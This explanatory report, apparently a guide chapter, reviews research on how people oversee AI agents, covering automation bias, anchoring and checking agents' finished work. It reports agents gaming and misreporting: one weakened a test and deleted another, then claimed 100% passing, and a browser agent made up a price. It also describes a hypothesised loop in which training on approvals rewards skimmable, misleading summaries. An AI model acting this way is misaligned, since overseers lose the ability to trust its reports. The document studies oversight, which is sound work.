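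These experiments provide little evidence on whether reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare, though it seems natural that they would. In the flight simulation, people whose software missed two of 16 malfunctions per block did about as badly as people whose software missed seven. Even the lower rate is far more than a business would tolerate from a refund agent. The AI was wrong in four of the seven tables that counted in the annotation experiment, and in about half of the aircraft rounds. The shop's limit is 3%, so a reviewer there could go through 30 cases and find nothing wrong, then be expected to look just as carefully at the next one. Catch rates from experiments with such frequent AI errors may therefore be too optimistic for live use.

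### Anchoring on the first answer

Some reviewers check an answer and still end up too close to it. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If an expert's unaided estimate is 20% tumour cells, the AI predicts 40% and the expert's final answer is 30%, the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the expert adopted it completely.

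Rosbach and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much the experts' earlier estimates and the AI's predictions each contributed to the final answers. The experts' estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's predictions 0.44. With the time limit, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

A weight near one half may be reasonable, because two independent estimates are often better than one. The researchers cite work suggesting that a person should generally move about halfway towards well-intentioned, independent advice. People typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice from others, which suggests that they often give it too little weight. But the experts also moved towards the AI when its prediction was worse than their own first estimate, which is a stronger sign of a problem. They moved less in those cases, so they could recognise poor advice to some extent,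 but they couldn't disregard it.

The same thing could happen with partial refunds. Suppose a customer reports that three of six glasses arrived broken, and the agent offers £35 on a £40 order. A reviewer judging from the photos alone might decide on £20, but after seeing the agent's offer, the same reviewer may settle on £28 and consider that a firm correction. The shop's records would show an override, although the customer still got £8 too much.

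### Where the evidence for the bias is weaker

Some studies have looked for automation bias and found little or none. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations. They counted nine with evidence of automation bias and four without. (The count is approximate, because one study appears twice in their list of nine.)

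Whether a study found automation bias seems to depend on who took part. Most of the studies that found it tested crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, or experts on tasks outside their job. All four studies that didn't find it tested experts on realistic tasks in their own field. A few other studies of experts doing their own work did find the bias, but the evidence was much weaker.

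Ziadeh and Knoche infer that much of the reported bias may come from participants who had no incentive to review the AI's answers properly. If so, the shop could expect better from experienced refund staff than the annotation experiment suggests. But in that experiment, Beck and colleagues offered half the annotators a bonus of 75 pence for finishing in the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or the annotators may have already been trying and not known enough to do better.

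Expertise doesn't remove the problem either. Some of the pathology experts gave up correct answers even on a routine task in their own field. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, and that it can affect teams as well as individuals. The cadets also accepted some wrong advice, but at a lower rate, so training might still reduce the bias.

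More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. On the 0-to-1 scale, reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up through the four experience categories, or by 0.18 between people with less than five years' experience and those with more than 15. Relying less made them less vulnerable to bad advice but may also have led them to ignore good advice. Experts who were more confident in their AI-aided answers tended to have relied more on the AI, so organizations that ask reviewers how confident they are shouldn't treat a high score as proof of careful checking.

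### Reviewers who distrust the system

Some people have the opposite tendency, called algorithm aversion, and reject automated advice that is better than their own judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed in 2015 that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than people overall. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its answer.

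Attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of performance in the annotation experiment. People who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. But fewer than half of the participants had completed the attitude survey, and people who dislike AI may differ from others in ways the survey didn't measure. In the aircraft experiment, trust in AI didn't predict who would follow wrong advice. The shop doesn't yet have enough evidence to justify hiring sceptics, but an evaluator should be wary if everyone who reviews the agent also pushed to buy it.

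Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds. This figure probably exaggerates distrust, which it makes look far more common than automation bias. The number of rounds in the calculation is close to the number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the calculation seems to include rounds in which a person's first answer already matched the advice. Someone who was right from the start and kept the same answer would then count as rejecting correct advice. The researchers caution that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

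The pathology experiment is a clearer example of experts being slow to defer to an AI. They crossed the 25% threshold to agree with it in only 67 of 560 estimates, and the researchers thought they were reluctant to accept a contradictory suggestion, whether it was right or wrong. If refund reviewers behave like this, they will reject some correct work, and their approval rate will make the agent look worse than it is. The evaluator has to measure both how often reviewers catch failures and how often they accept correct work, since a reviewer who rejects every case would catch every failure.

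### When a missed error is a bias

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a more basic objection to research on complacency. It can be rational to check a reliable system less often, so a researcher needs to know the optimal rate of checking before calling anyone complacent. Missed errors alone don't show complacency, because even someone who checks at the optimal rate will miss some.

A simple version of the calculation shows what the standard requires. A check is worth making when its expected benefit is greater than its cost:

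chance that the case is a failure × chance that the check finds it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose opening the ledger costs the refund shop £1 of staff time, a check finds 90% of failures, and each failure found saves £40 (all invented figures). If 5% of cases fail, the average check saves £1.80 and is worth making. If 1% fail, it saves £0.36 and isn't worth making. Checking breaks even at a failure rate of about 2.8%. Below that rate, a reviewer who skips the ledger has made a sensible decision, even if they happen to miss the cracked kettle case.

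The calculation depends on the failure rate, which the evaluator is trying to find out. If the payment provider changes its error codes and failures go from 1% to 10%, reviewers who have stopped opening the ledger may not notice for weeks. Some checks are therefore worth making for the information they provide, even when the errors they are likely to catch don't justify the time. Skipping a check may also be rational for a reviewer with a daily quota but bad policy for the shop, because the reviewer saves time while the customer loses any refund that failed.

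The flight simulation provides some evidence against a purely rational explanation. Someone monitoring efficiently would watch software that catches 56% of malfunctions more closely than software that catches 88%, yet Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups of users. People whose software alternated between those rates caught many more malfunctions and did no worse on their other tasks. But the experimenters had told everyone to focus on those other tasks and hadn't specified how much a missed malfunction mattered, so nobody can calculate the optimal rate of checking.

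In the aircraft experiment, members of the public got only 52% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have got about 50%. Someone that close to guessing has good reason to accept a recommendation from a system that has supposedly been tested extensively, and it seems harsh to call that bias if the recommendation turns out to be wrong. The cadets, who got 77% right, had better reason to trust their own judgment. The groups still differed after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill at the task doesn't seem to explain the whole difference.

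To attribute a missed error to automation bias, an evaluator needs evidence that the reviewer would probably have judged the case correctly without the system's answer. The evaluator also needs evidence that the reviewer either had the contrary evidence in front of them or should have looked for it, given the failure rate and the stakes. A reviewer who approves the kettle refund after seeing that the ledger shows no payment meets this standard. A reviewer who approves an invalid claim because the policy is unclear does not, because they would probably have made the same mistake without the agent.

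What the shop should do about missed errors depends on why reviewers miss them. A clearer policy would help reviewers who didn't know the rule, and a lighter workload would help those who had no time to check, but reviewers who give the agent's answer too much weight may need to judge the case before seeing that answer. The cause makes no difference to the success rate. Even a reviewer who skips the ledger for good economic reasons doesn't learn whether the customer was paid, so the evaluator can't count that approval as evidence that the agent succeeded.

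## What to expect of people who oversee agents

The people in those experiments judged one answer at a time, such as a figure in a table or the shape of an aircraft. Someone who oversees an agent receives finished work, and the fault may lie in any of the steps that produced it. In the kettle case, a reviewer at the refund shop can read the agent's message in ten seconds, but the trace might run to several pages, with the payment tool's error on a single line of the third page.

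Most of the evidence again comes from coding agents, because researchers can establish whether code works without asking the reviewer or the agent.

### Why finished work is harder to review

Agents often produce more than the people overseeing them can read. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Only 20% reported logging or auditing what their agents did. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 after agents arrived.

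The reviewer also hasn't followed the work. People who write their own code know which edge cases they considered and which they skipped, but a reviewer has to work this out from the result. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers. One compared reviewing an agent's code to reading somebody else's handwriting. Others pointed out that they have to start the review again after every correction, because an agent asked to fix one thing may change several others.

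Agents often test their own work too, and a passing test gives the reviewer another reason to accept it. *FeatureArc* (2026) compared agents' own test results with hidden tests on a benchmark where agents develop software in stages. When a stage ended with the agent's own test passing, the code passed the hidden tests only 52.7% of the time, or 24.5% if the previous stage had failed. The agent's test result was a weak predictor even when the researchers compared attempts at the same stage of the same task. The code passed the hidden tests in 52.9% of attempts where the agent's last test had passed, and in 47.9% where it had failed.

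A test covers only what its writer thought to include. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), an agent wrote correct code for a document service, but its tests didn't cover one of the rules the code followed. When the researchers planted a fault that broke this rule, all the agent's tests still passed, but an independent verifier caught the fault.

An agent may also change the tests. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to repair failing tests. In one case, the agent took a test that checked whether a value equalled 5 and rewrote it so that nearly any value would pass. In another, it deleted a test it couldn't repair, then reported that 100% of the remaining tests had passed.

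Some researchers have suggested that people could review short statements of what code should do, which would take less time than reading the code. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programmers can judge such statements when they are written as assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a stated condition is false. The researchers showed 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, a series of functions with assertions written by AI models.

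The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both judgements. In one problem, where the function listed the items that two lists had in common, 92% of people accepted the correct assertion, but only 10% noticed that the incorrect one would reject a right answer if a shared item appeared twice in the first list. AI-written explanations didn't help overall, and those that left out a condition made people more confident than they were with no explanation. Reviewing a smaller piece of work therefore saves time but doesn't guarantee a better review.

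### An experiment with a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested people on a whole task. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. It took a visible failure for several of them to realise that they weren't checking properly. One had relied on an AI until it cited an article that didn't exist.

The experiment itself had 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, who all knew at least basic Python. Each did six short programming tasks in two rounds of three. They read a brief, asked an agent to write one function, and could then read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. In each round, the agent produced three kinds of work in varying order:

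- correct code
- code with a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks supplied with the task
- code with an obvious defect, which failed those checks and came with a comment pointing to the problem.

Participants' code had to pass the checks before they could submit it. The instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functionality and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

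Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. As in Skitka's flight simulation, an accurate warning at the start didn't stop people from relying on a signal they knew was incomplete.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the cases they resolved and 5.8 on those they missed. Some of the extra time probably went on repairing defects they had already found, so we can't conclude that five more minutes would have been enough to resolve the missed cases. People also didn't always do better on the tasks they spent longer on. They averaged 8.7 minutes on a task where only 1 in 12 caught the defect, and 6.1 minutes on one where 9 in 12 did.

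The hardest task was to merge overlapping class times in a timetable. The agent's code also merged back-to-back classes, so a class ending at ten o'clock and another starting at ten in the same room became one long class. The fault was a single wrong symbol, "less than or equal to" where the code needed "less than".

Programming skill was associated with finding defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents showed no such association, so the refund shop shouldn't assume that staff who use AI a lot will make better reviewers. The equivalent skill in the shop is probably knowledge of the policy and the payment system.

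### Where the checking broke down

In the task with the highest catch rate, the agent had to write a function that totalled each member's charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. Its code ignored refunds too, so a member who had paid £40 and got £40 back would still have a total of £40.

A participant could sensibly rerun the example in the brief or ask the agent to check its code, and still miss the fault. Testing a cancelled charge would address a real requirement but wouldn't reveal the fault, because the code handled cancellations correctly. The participant needed to test a charge with an equal refund, or read the code that handled refunds. They then had to realise that the total should be zero, correct the code and test it again.

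Dissanayake and colleagues traced all 71 cases through these steps:

| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Resolved the defect | 28 |

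More than half of the misses came from general checks. One participant copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle the edge cases. Another had the agent write tests, then ran them. Both checked the work in some sense, but they relied on the agent to identify what could be wrong with it.

The five people who produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it most resemble the refund reviewer who sees no payment in the ledger and decides that the ledger must be slow. It is harder to say whether automation bias caused the 23 failures that ended with general checks, because nobody in the experiment reviewed a human colleague's code. People might have missed the same defects in a colleague's code because they didn't know what to test.

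People can get better at resolving silent defects. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51% in the second. They made extra checks about as often, in roughly 92% of cases, but recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. The feedback may have helped, but so may practice, and one participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap. The experiment can't separate these explanations because everyone received feedback. Average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 in the first round to 4.09 in the second.

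### After a visible failure

An obvious error may make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

The second group had only six people, and the two groups shared just two of the six tasks, which matters because some defects were much easier to find than others. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for each task's average catch rate. But visible failures didn't improve detection overall. Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those after it.

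The published figures also differ by one case. The two groups total 13 resolved defects out of 35, while a rate of 40% implies 14. One more resolved defect in the smaller group would double its rate. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, but it is too fragile to support a rule such as giving reviewers an obvious error every hour to keep them alert.

### Feeling careful, acting carefully and finding the defect

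Dissanayake and colleagues use their results to separate three things that people tend to treat as one:

- **Perceived oversight** is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the work. The researchers measured it by asking participants how thorough they had been and how confident they were.
- **Behavioural oversight** is what an observer can see people do to check the work, such as opening the brief again, reading the code or running a test.
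- **Effective oversight** is whether they found the defect and fixed it.

Organisations usually have records only of behavioural oversight. The refund shop's software might log that a reviewer opened the trace, scrolled to the end and spent two minutes on the case. A similar log in the experiment would have recorded extra checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but people left the defect in place in 37 of those 65.

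A manager who ranks reviewers by counting clicks or keystrokes might put the most careful one last. Participants spent 62% of their time not typing in the cases they resolved and 43% in those they missed, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably distinguished caught defects from missed ones.

Participants rated themselves as more thorough when they had done better, but their confidence was high whether or not they had found the defect. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the one they caught. The shop could reasonably take a second look at cases where a reviewer reports having been less thorough than usual, but it couldn't use the ratings to pick its best reviewer, because participants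 who generally gave high ratings hadn't necessarily checked more than those who gave low ones.

A more informative log would record what the reviewer tested and found. An evaluator can learn far more from "Looked for a £40 payment to the original card in the ledger and found none" than from "ledger opened, 14:32". Detailed entries also make it obvious when a reviewer has made only general checks. The shop would still need ground truth to know how often its reviewers are right.

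### Shortcuts that developers take at work

Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues about oversight outside the laboratory reported four kinds of work: setting limits and instructions before the agent starts, planning the task with it, watching it as it runs, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched it run. Most had divided the job into small tasks that the agent finished quickly, so they waited for the result.

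When they reviewed that result, they relied on four shortcuts:

1. **They treated the plan as a record of the work.** Having agreed a plan with the agent, they judged the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
2. **They treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.** One explained that test results were easier to review than the code.
3. **They skimmed.** They glanced at summaries, explanations and the names of functions, and expected anything wrong to stand out.
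4. **They trusted the agent most where they knew least.** One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he or she hadn't known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

The last shortcut is the most worrying because it removes scrutiny where the reviewer is least able to notice a mistake. This developer had reviewed every line and thought it all looked legitimate, so a log would have recorded a complete review.

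Relying on tests is easier to defend. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and made sure they captured everything the product manager or designer wanted. That could work for a well-specified program, and it resembles how the shop uses the ledger to establish whether a payment happened without reading the trace. But people would have to write the tests or review them thoroughly. *FeatureArc* and the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues give reasons to doubt tests that an agent wrote and a person only glanced at.

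Not everyone took these shortcuts. One developer read and approved every line of serious work, because colleagues would expect them to know exactly how it worked. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 56% of developers said they inspected the changes in an agent's code and 38% said they relied on automated tests, although those who read the code carefully often didn't take the same care over the actions they let the agent perform. Respondents may also have overstated how carefully they check. The interviews are limited too, because 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all were interviewed in July and August 2025. Agents have since taken on longer tasks, which are harder to divide into pieces that a person can check at a glance.

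### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". It is a position paper that argues in four steps from other people's research and reports no experiment of its own.

Overseeing an agent requires attention, an understanding of what the agent is doing, and skill at the underlying task. Agents produce more than people can follow and keep asking for approval, so people fall back on quick judgements. People who hand over the work also stop practising it and gradually lose the skill they need to check it, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators. Developers may use approvals to train the next version of the agent. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would weaken oversight further.

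The evidence for the second step is good. *Looks Fine to Me* and the developers' shortcuts both fit it. However, Passi co-wrote the interview study, so the position paper's use of it isn't independent confirmation.

The third step, that using agents erodes the ability to oversee them, is much less certain. Skill clearly matters, given the gap between beginners and advanced programmers, so losing it would probably do harm. But if the claim were true, participants who used agents most should have done worse, and they did about as well as the others. That is weak evidence against the claim, because the study was small, relied on self-reported experience and didn't follow anyone over time. The improvement in the second round is weak evidence either way, since skills erode over months and the experiment lasted one session.

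Other evidence shows that people understand less of the work they delegate. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that people who used a coding agent completed their first task more accurately than people who used a chatbot, but scored substantially lower on questions about their own code. When they extended the code without the agent, they did only slightly better than the chatbot users, and worse once the researchers adjusted for their more accurate first task. This is a serious problem for anyone who must later find a fault in that code, though it doesn't show that people lose the ability to program.

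The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews a 2025 study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. When they worked without AI, the share of procedures in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before their hospitals introduced AI assistance to 22.4% afterward. Critics replied that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, that only 19 doctors took part, and that other measures, such as the number of adenomas found per procedure, didn't decline significantly.

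A better study would have to separate lost skill from these other explanations. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes introducing a checking tool to teams in random order, measuring everyone's expertise beforehand, and later testing people on comparable tasks without the tool. The refund shop could run a small version of this test by having staff decide a few claims each month without the agent, though with a handful of reviewers it could detect only a large decline in skill.

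Mitchell and colleagues present the fourth step as a potential feedback loop and don't document a complete case of it, but each part of the loop is plausible. If the refund agent's supplier trained it on reviewers' approvals, the agent would earn a reward for the message "refund processed" in the kettle case whenever a reviewer didn't open the ledger. The supplier could break the loop by training the agent on the ledger instead.

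They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while following a plan with many steps. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. These are good reasons not to rely on adaptation, but they don't rule it out. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did improve after seeing their mistakes, but most people who oversee agents never get to see theirs.

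### What laboratory tasks leave out

Professionals checking their own code could do better than the 36 participants. They know the rest of the program and what its users need, they may have to explain the code to colleagues, and they suffer if the code breaks. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that he or she would have checked more on a serious task. Professionals also have colleagues who may catch what they miss, and they can return to the code the next day.

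People who oversee agents could also do worse than the participants in the experiment. Each experimental task involved one short function and a brief that listed every requirement, whereas a real change may affect dozens of files and have no written requirements. Two-thirds of the agent's solutions in the experiment were defective, far more than most developers would see at work.

Another difficulty is that the researchers chose the defects. Silent defects do occur without anyone planting them. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 attempts by agents to repair security flaws, and concluded that tests and AI model reviews weren't enough to detect them. But nobody knows whether natural defects are usually as easy to find as the billing fault or as hard as the timetable one. Catch rates ranged from 8% to 75% across the six tasks, so a different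 selection could have moved the overall figure of 39% far in either direction.

The catch rate of the refund shop's reviewers would likewise depend on which mistakes the agent makes that month.

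## Setting up a review that keeps judgement independent

The refund shop can choose what reviewers see and when they must commit to an answer. An approval screen usually shows the agent's answer first, next to a button that accepts it. The evaluator needs the reviewer to work out what the customer was owed, but a reviewer who starts from the agent's answer is deciding whether to disagree with it.

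### The order of review

1. **Hide the system's verdict.** Remove the agent's decision, its message to the customer, its explanation, any confidence score, and the verdicts of earlier reviewers and AI judges.
2. **Show the goal and the raw evidence.** The goal is the definition of success that the evaluator wrote in advance. The evidence should come straight from the records, because an agent that selects the evidence can leave out whatever contradicts it.
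3. **Have the reviewer record a judgement and the evidence for it.** "Can't tell" must be one of the options. The software then locks the entry.
4. **Reveal the system's answer**, along with its reasons.
5. **Record any change and the reason for it.** The reviewer may change the judgement but has to name the evidence that prompted the change. The software keeps both answers.

Take the customer who paid £40 for six glasses and reported that three had arrived broken. The agent refunded £35. (The case and its figures are invented.)

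| Step | What the reviewer can see | What the reviewer records |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | Nothing from the agent, and no ledger | |
| Show | The order, the customer's message, two photos, and a policy of refunding damaged items in proportion to the price | |
| Judge | The same | £20 owed, because the photos show three broken glasses out of six |
| Reveal | The £35 payment, and the agent's note that a fourth glass is chipped | |
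| Change | The photos again | £26.67 owed, because the second photo shows a chip in a fourth glass |

The screen has to hide the ledger at first because a £35 payment would reveal the agent's decision. Software can check separately that the money arrived.

The agent was right about the chip but still overpaid by £8.33, so the case fails. If the reviewer had instead raised the answer to £35 because "the agent's explanation seems fair", the evaluator should have kept the first answer of £20. A change should count only if the reviewer cites something another person could find in the records.

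Sometimes the reviewer has to see the output to judge it. Before reading a summary of a legal file, for example, the reviewer can read the file and list the clauses a good summary must mention. Someone reviewing code can write down what to test before looking at the agent's own tests.

The full procedure takes longer than clicking "approve". At six minutes a case (an invented figure), the shop's 10,000 monthly cases would take 1,000 hours, so the shop would use it only for a sample and for expensive claims.

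### Why the reviewer answers first

IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* describes experiments in which people could answer or decline each of six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. People without AI declined 36% of the time, and people who could consult an AI model declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments, accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it.

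The fall in accuracy is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that the model nearly always got wrong. It is more relevant to the shop that people stopped answering "I don't know", since the right verdict on a blurry photo is often "can't tell". People also became less willing to say they didn't know when the advice appeared without their asking, as it does on an approval screen. Small rewards and penalties made them more cautious but didn't remove the effect. The work has not yet been peer reviewed.

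Reviewers who have already seen the agent's case don't regain their independence by writing down their reasons. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference (working out cause and effect from data) analyse a dataset with a coding agent. For each decision, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. On four analytical decisions, the specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Asked later to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

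Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't an error. These specialists also worked alongside the agent, whereas a refund reviewer comes in after it has finished. But the trial still gives the shop a good reason to collect the reviewer's judgement and evidence before the reveal, because a justification written later may repeat the agent's reasoning, however fluent it is.

In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested "cognitive forcing", designs that interrupt quick acceptance of an AI's advice, for example by requiring people to answer before they see the AI's answer. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a team that adopts one will probably get complaints.

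Later experiments suggest that giving a first answer doesn't keep a reviewer's final answer independent. Everyone in the aircraft experiment by Kahn and colleagues answered before seeing a recommendation, and some still switched to a recommendation that was wrong. In the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, the agent's preference raised by 53 percentage points the rate at which specialists abandoned a side they had already taken. The main benefit of requiring a first answer is therefore that it records a judgement the agent couldn't have influenced.

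The reveal may also make reviewers less confident. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports on an experiment with 440 people, whose confidence fell when a computer recommendation disagreed with them and fell further among those who rejected it. A reviewer who correctly resists the agent may therefore feel less sure than one who gives in, so the shop shouldn't discard judgements because the reviewer became doubtful after the reveal. People are also poor at combining a prediction with their own opinion. A researcher interviewed by Krass for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy said that people consistently depart from probability theory when they update their beliefs, although he was discussing systems that classify cases, not generative AI.

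If the agent is usually right, hiding its answer from reviewers may make their decisions worse on average, and those decisions matter to customers. Step 4 exists for that reason. The shop can use the revised answer to settle the customer's claim and the first answer, with any documented correction, to judge the agent.

### Three studies of people checking an agent's work

A refund review involves a few documents, but checking a longer job means finding the relevant step among dozens. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for supervising an agent that operates a web browser. They ran three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company.

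In the first, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser, approve actions that couldn't be undone, and read a log with screenshots.

| Task | Wrong final results | What typically went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket | 1 of 9 | The basket lacked an item that the log listed |
| Save every tuna appetiser on a recipe site to a file | 5 of 10 | The agent never scrolled down to the appetiser section |
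| Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated a youth price that it couldn't find |

In the pizza case, a participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The participant read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, but the basket held only two. At the aquarium, the agent made up a youth price in six attempts. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the official website, said this defeated the purpose, and decided to trust it anyway.

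The researchers picked tasks that sometimes cause errors, so these failure rates don't apply to Magentic-UI in general. But they show that access to the plan, the log and the live browser isn't enough. Participants found the log long and repetitive, and several looked only at the final answer unless something in it seemed odd.

The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished job. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A "citation" design described the result in sentences linked to screenshots. A "specification" listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for the result, with a tick for each requirement met. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study.

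| Design | Wrong results judged correctly | Right results judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification did best but took longest. This comparison is only exploratory, because each design used different tasks, some of which may have been easier. Participants also found the specification disconnected from the story of what the agent had done, and they went back to the full log more often when using it.

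### Why a reasonable process misleads

Participants in the second study who accepted a wrong result often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps it followed were logical, "so I would believe it is correct". Another thought they could have followed a similar process themselves.

A good plan can contain a bad step. To calculate the aquarium savings, anyone would look up both prices, multiply the ticket price by four visits and subtract. An agent that makes up the youth price follows the same plan as one that finds it, so a flowchart of the plan doesn't reveal that the price was made up.

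A reasonable plan is useful evidence that a result is right only if right results come from reasonable plans much more often than wrong ones do. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of right results and 80% of wrong ones have a reasonable plan behind them. Seeing a reasonable plan would then raise a result's chance of being right from 50% to only 53%. An unreasonable plan would be stronger evidence that the result is wrong, and participants did catch some errors by noticing a missing step.

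Seeing evidence could mislead people in the same way. One participant accepted a wrong result because the information needed to check it was on the screen. Others didn't open every screenshot. Another pointed out that citations let people check the sources the agent used but not those it ignored. This is another reason to name in advance which records will decide the judgement, as in the claim-by-claim check.

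### A faster review with the same catch rate

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full log, so that clicking a requirement led to the relevant line and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four results with this interface and four with the original one. Half the results were wrong.

The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in units of how widely individual results vary. This makes it possible to compare effects measured in seconds with effects measured in points on a scale:

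g = correction × (average with the new design − average with the old design) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures the spread of individual results. The correction multiplies the effect by a number slightly below 1, because small samples tend to exaggerate effects. When participants found an error, their average time fell by 41.2 seconds. Dividing by a standard deviation of 61.7 seconds gives −0.67, and the correction brings this to −0.65. The minus sign means the new design was faster. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

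| Measure | Original interface | New interface | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when finding an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when missing an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The intervals are wide because the study was small, and the first two include zero, so even the gain in speed could be due to chance.

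The improvement in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48, and neither involved catching an error. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each interface, and that they wrongly rejected two correct results with the original interface and none with the new one. On the shop's two measures, the catch rate stayed at 54% and the acceptance rate for correct work rose from 92% to 100%.

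The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original interface, participants were noticeably less confident on average when they accepted a wrong result (3.64) than when they accepted a right one (5.05). With the new interface, the averages were 4.82 for wrong results and 4.71 for right ones. An evaluator who sent low-confidence approvals for a second review would have caught some of the misses under the old design, but confidence would have been little help in finding them under the new one.

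The green ticks may have contributed. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a tick. Participants then saw the agent's own claim presented as the result of an inspection. A checklist on the shop's review screen should take its ticks from the ledger and the identity service, and leave everything else blank for the reviewer to fill in.

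### When the idea of success shifts

Participants also changed their minds about what counted as correct. One asked for all the relevant recipes, received five of the six, and decided that five was "probably good enough". Others added dishes after seeing the menu, or asked for a different file format after the agent delivered the one they had requested. When the restaurant's website failed, one participant gave up on the original order and asked for a table comparing several restaurants.

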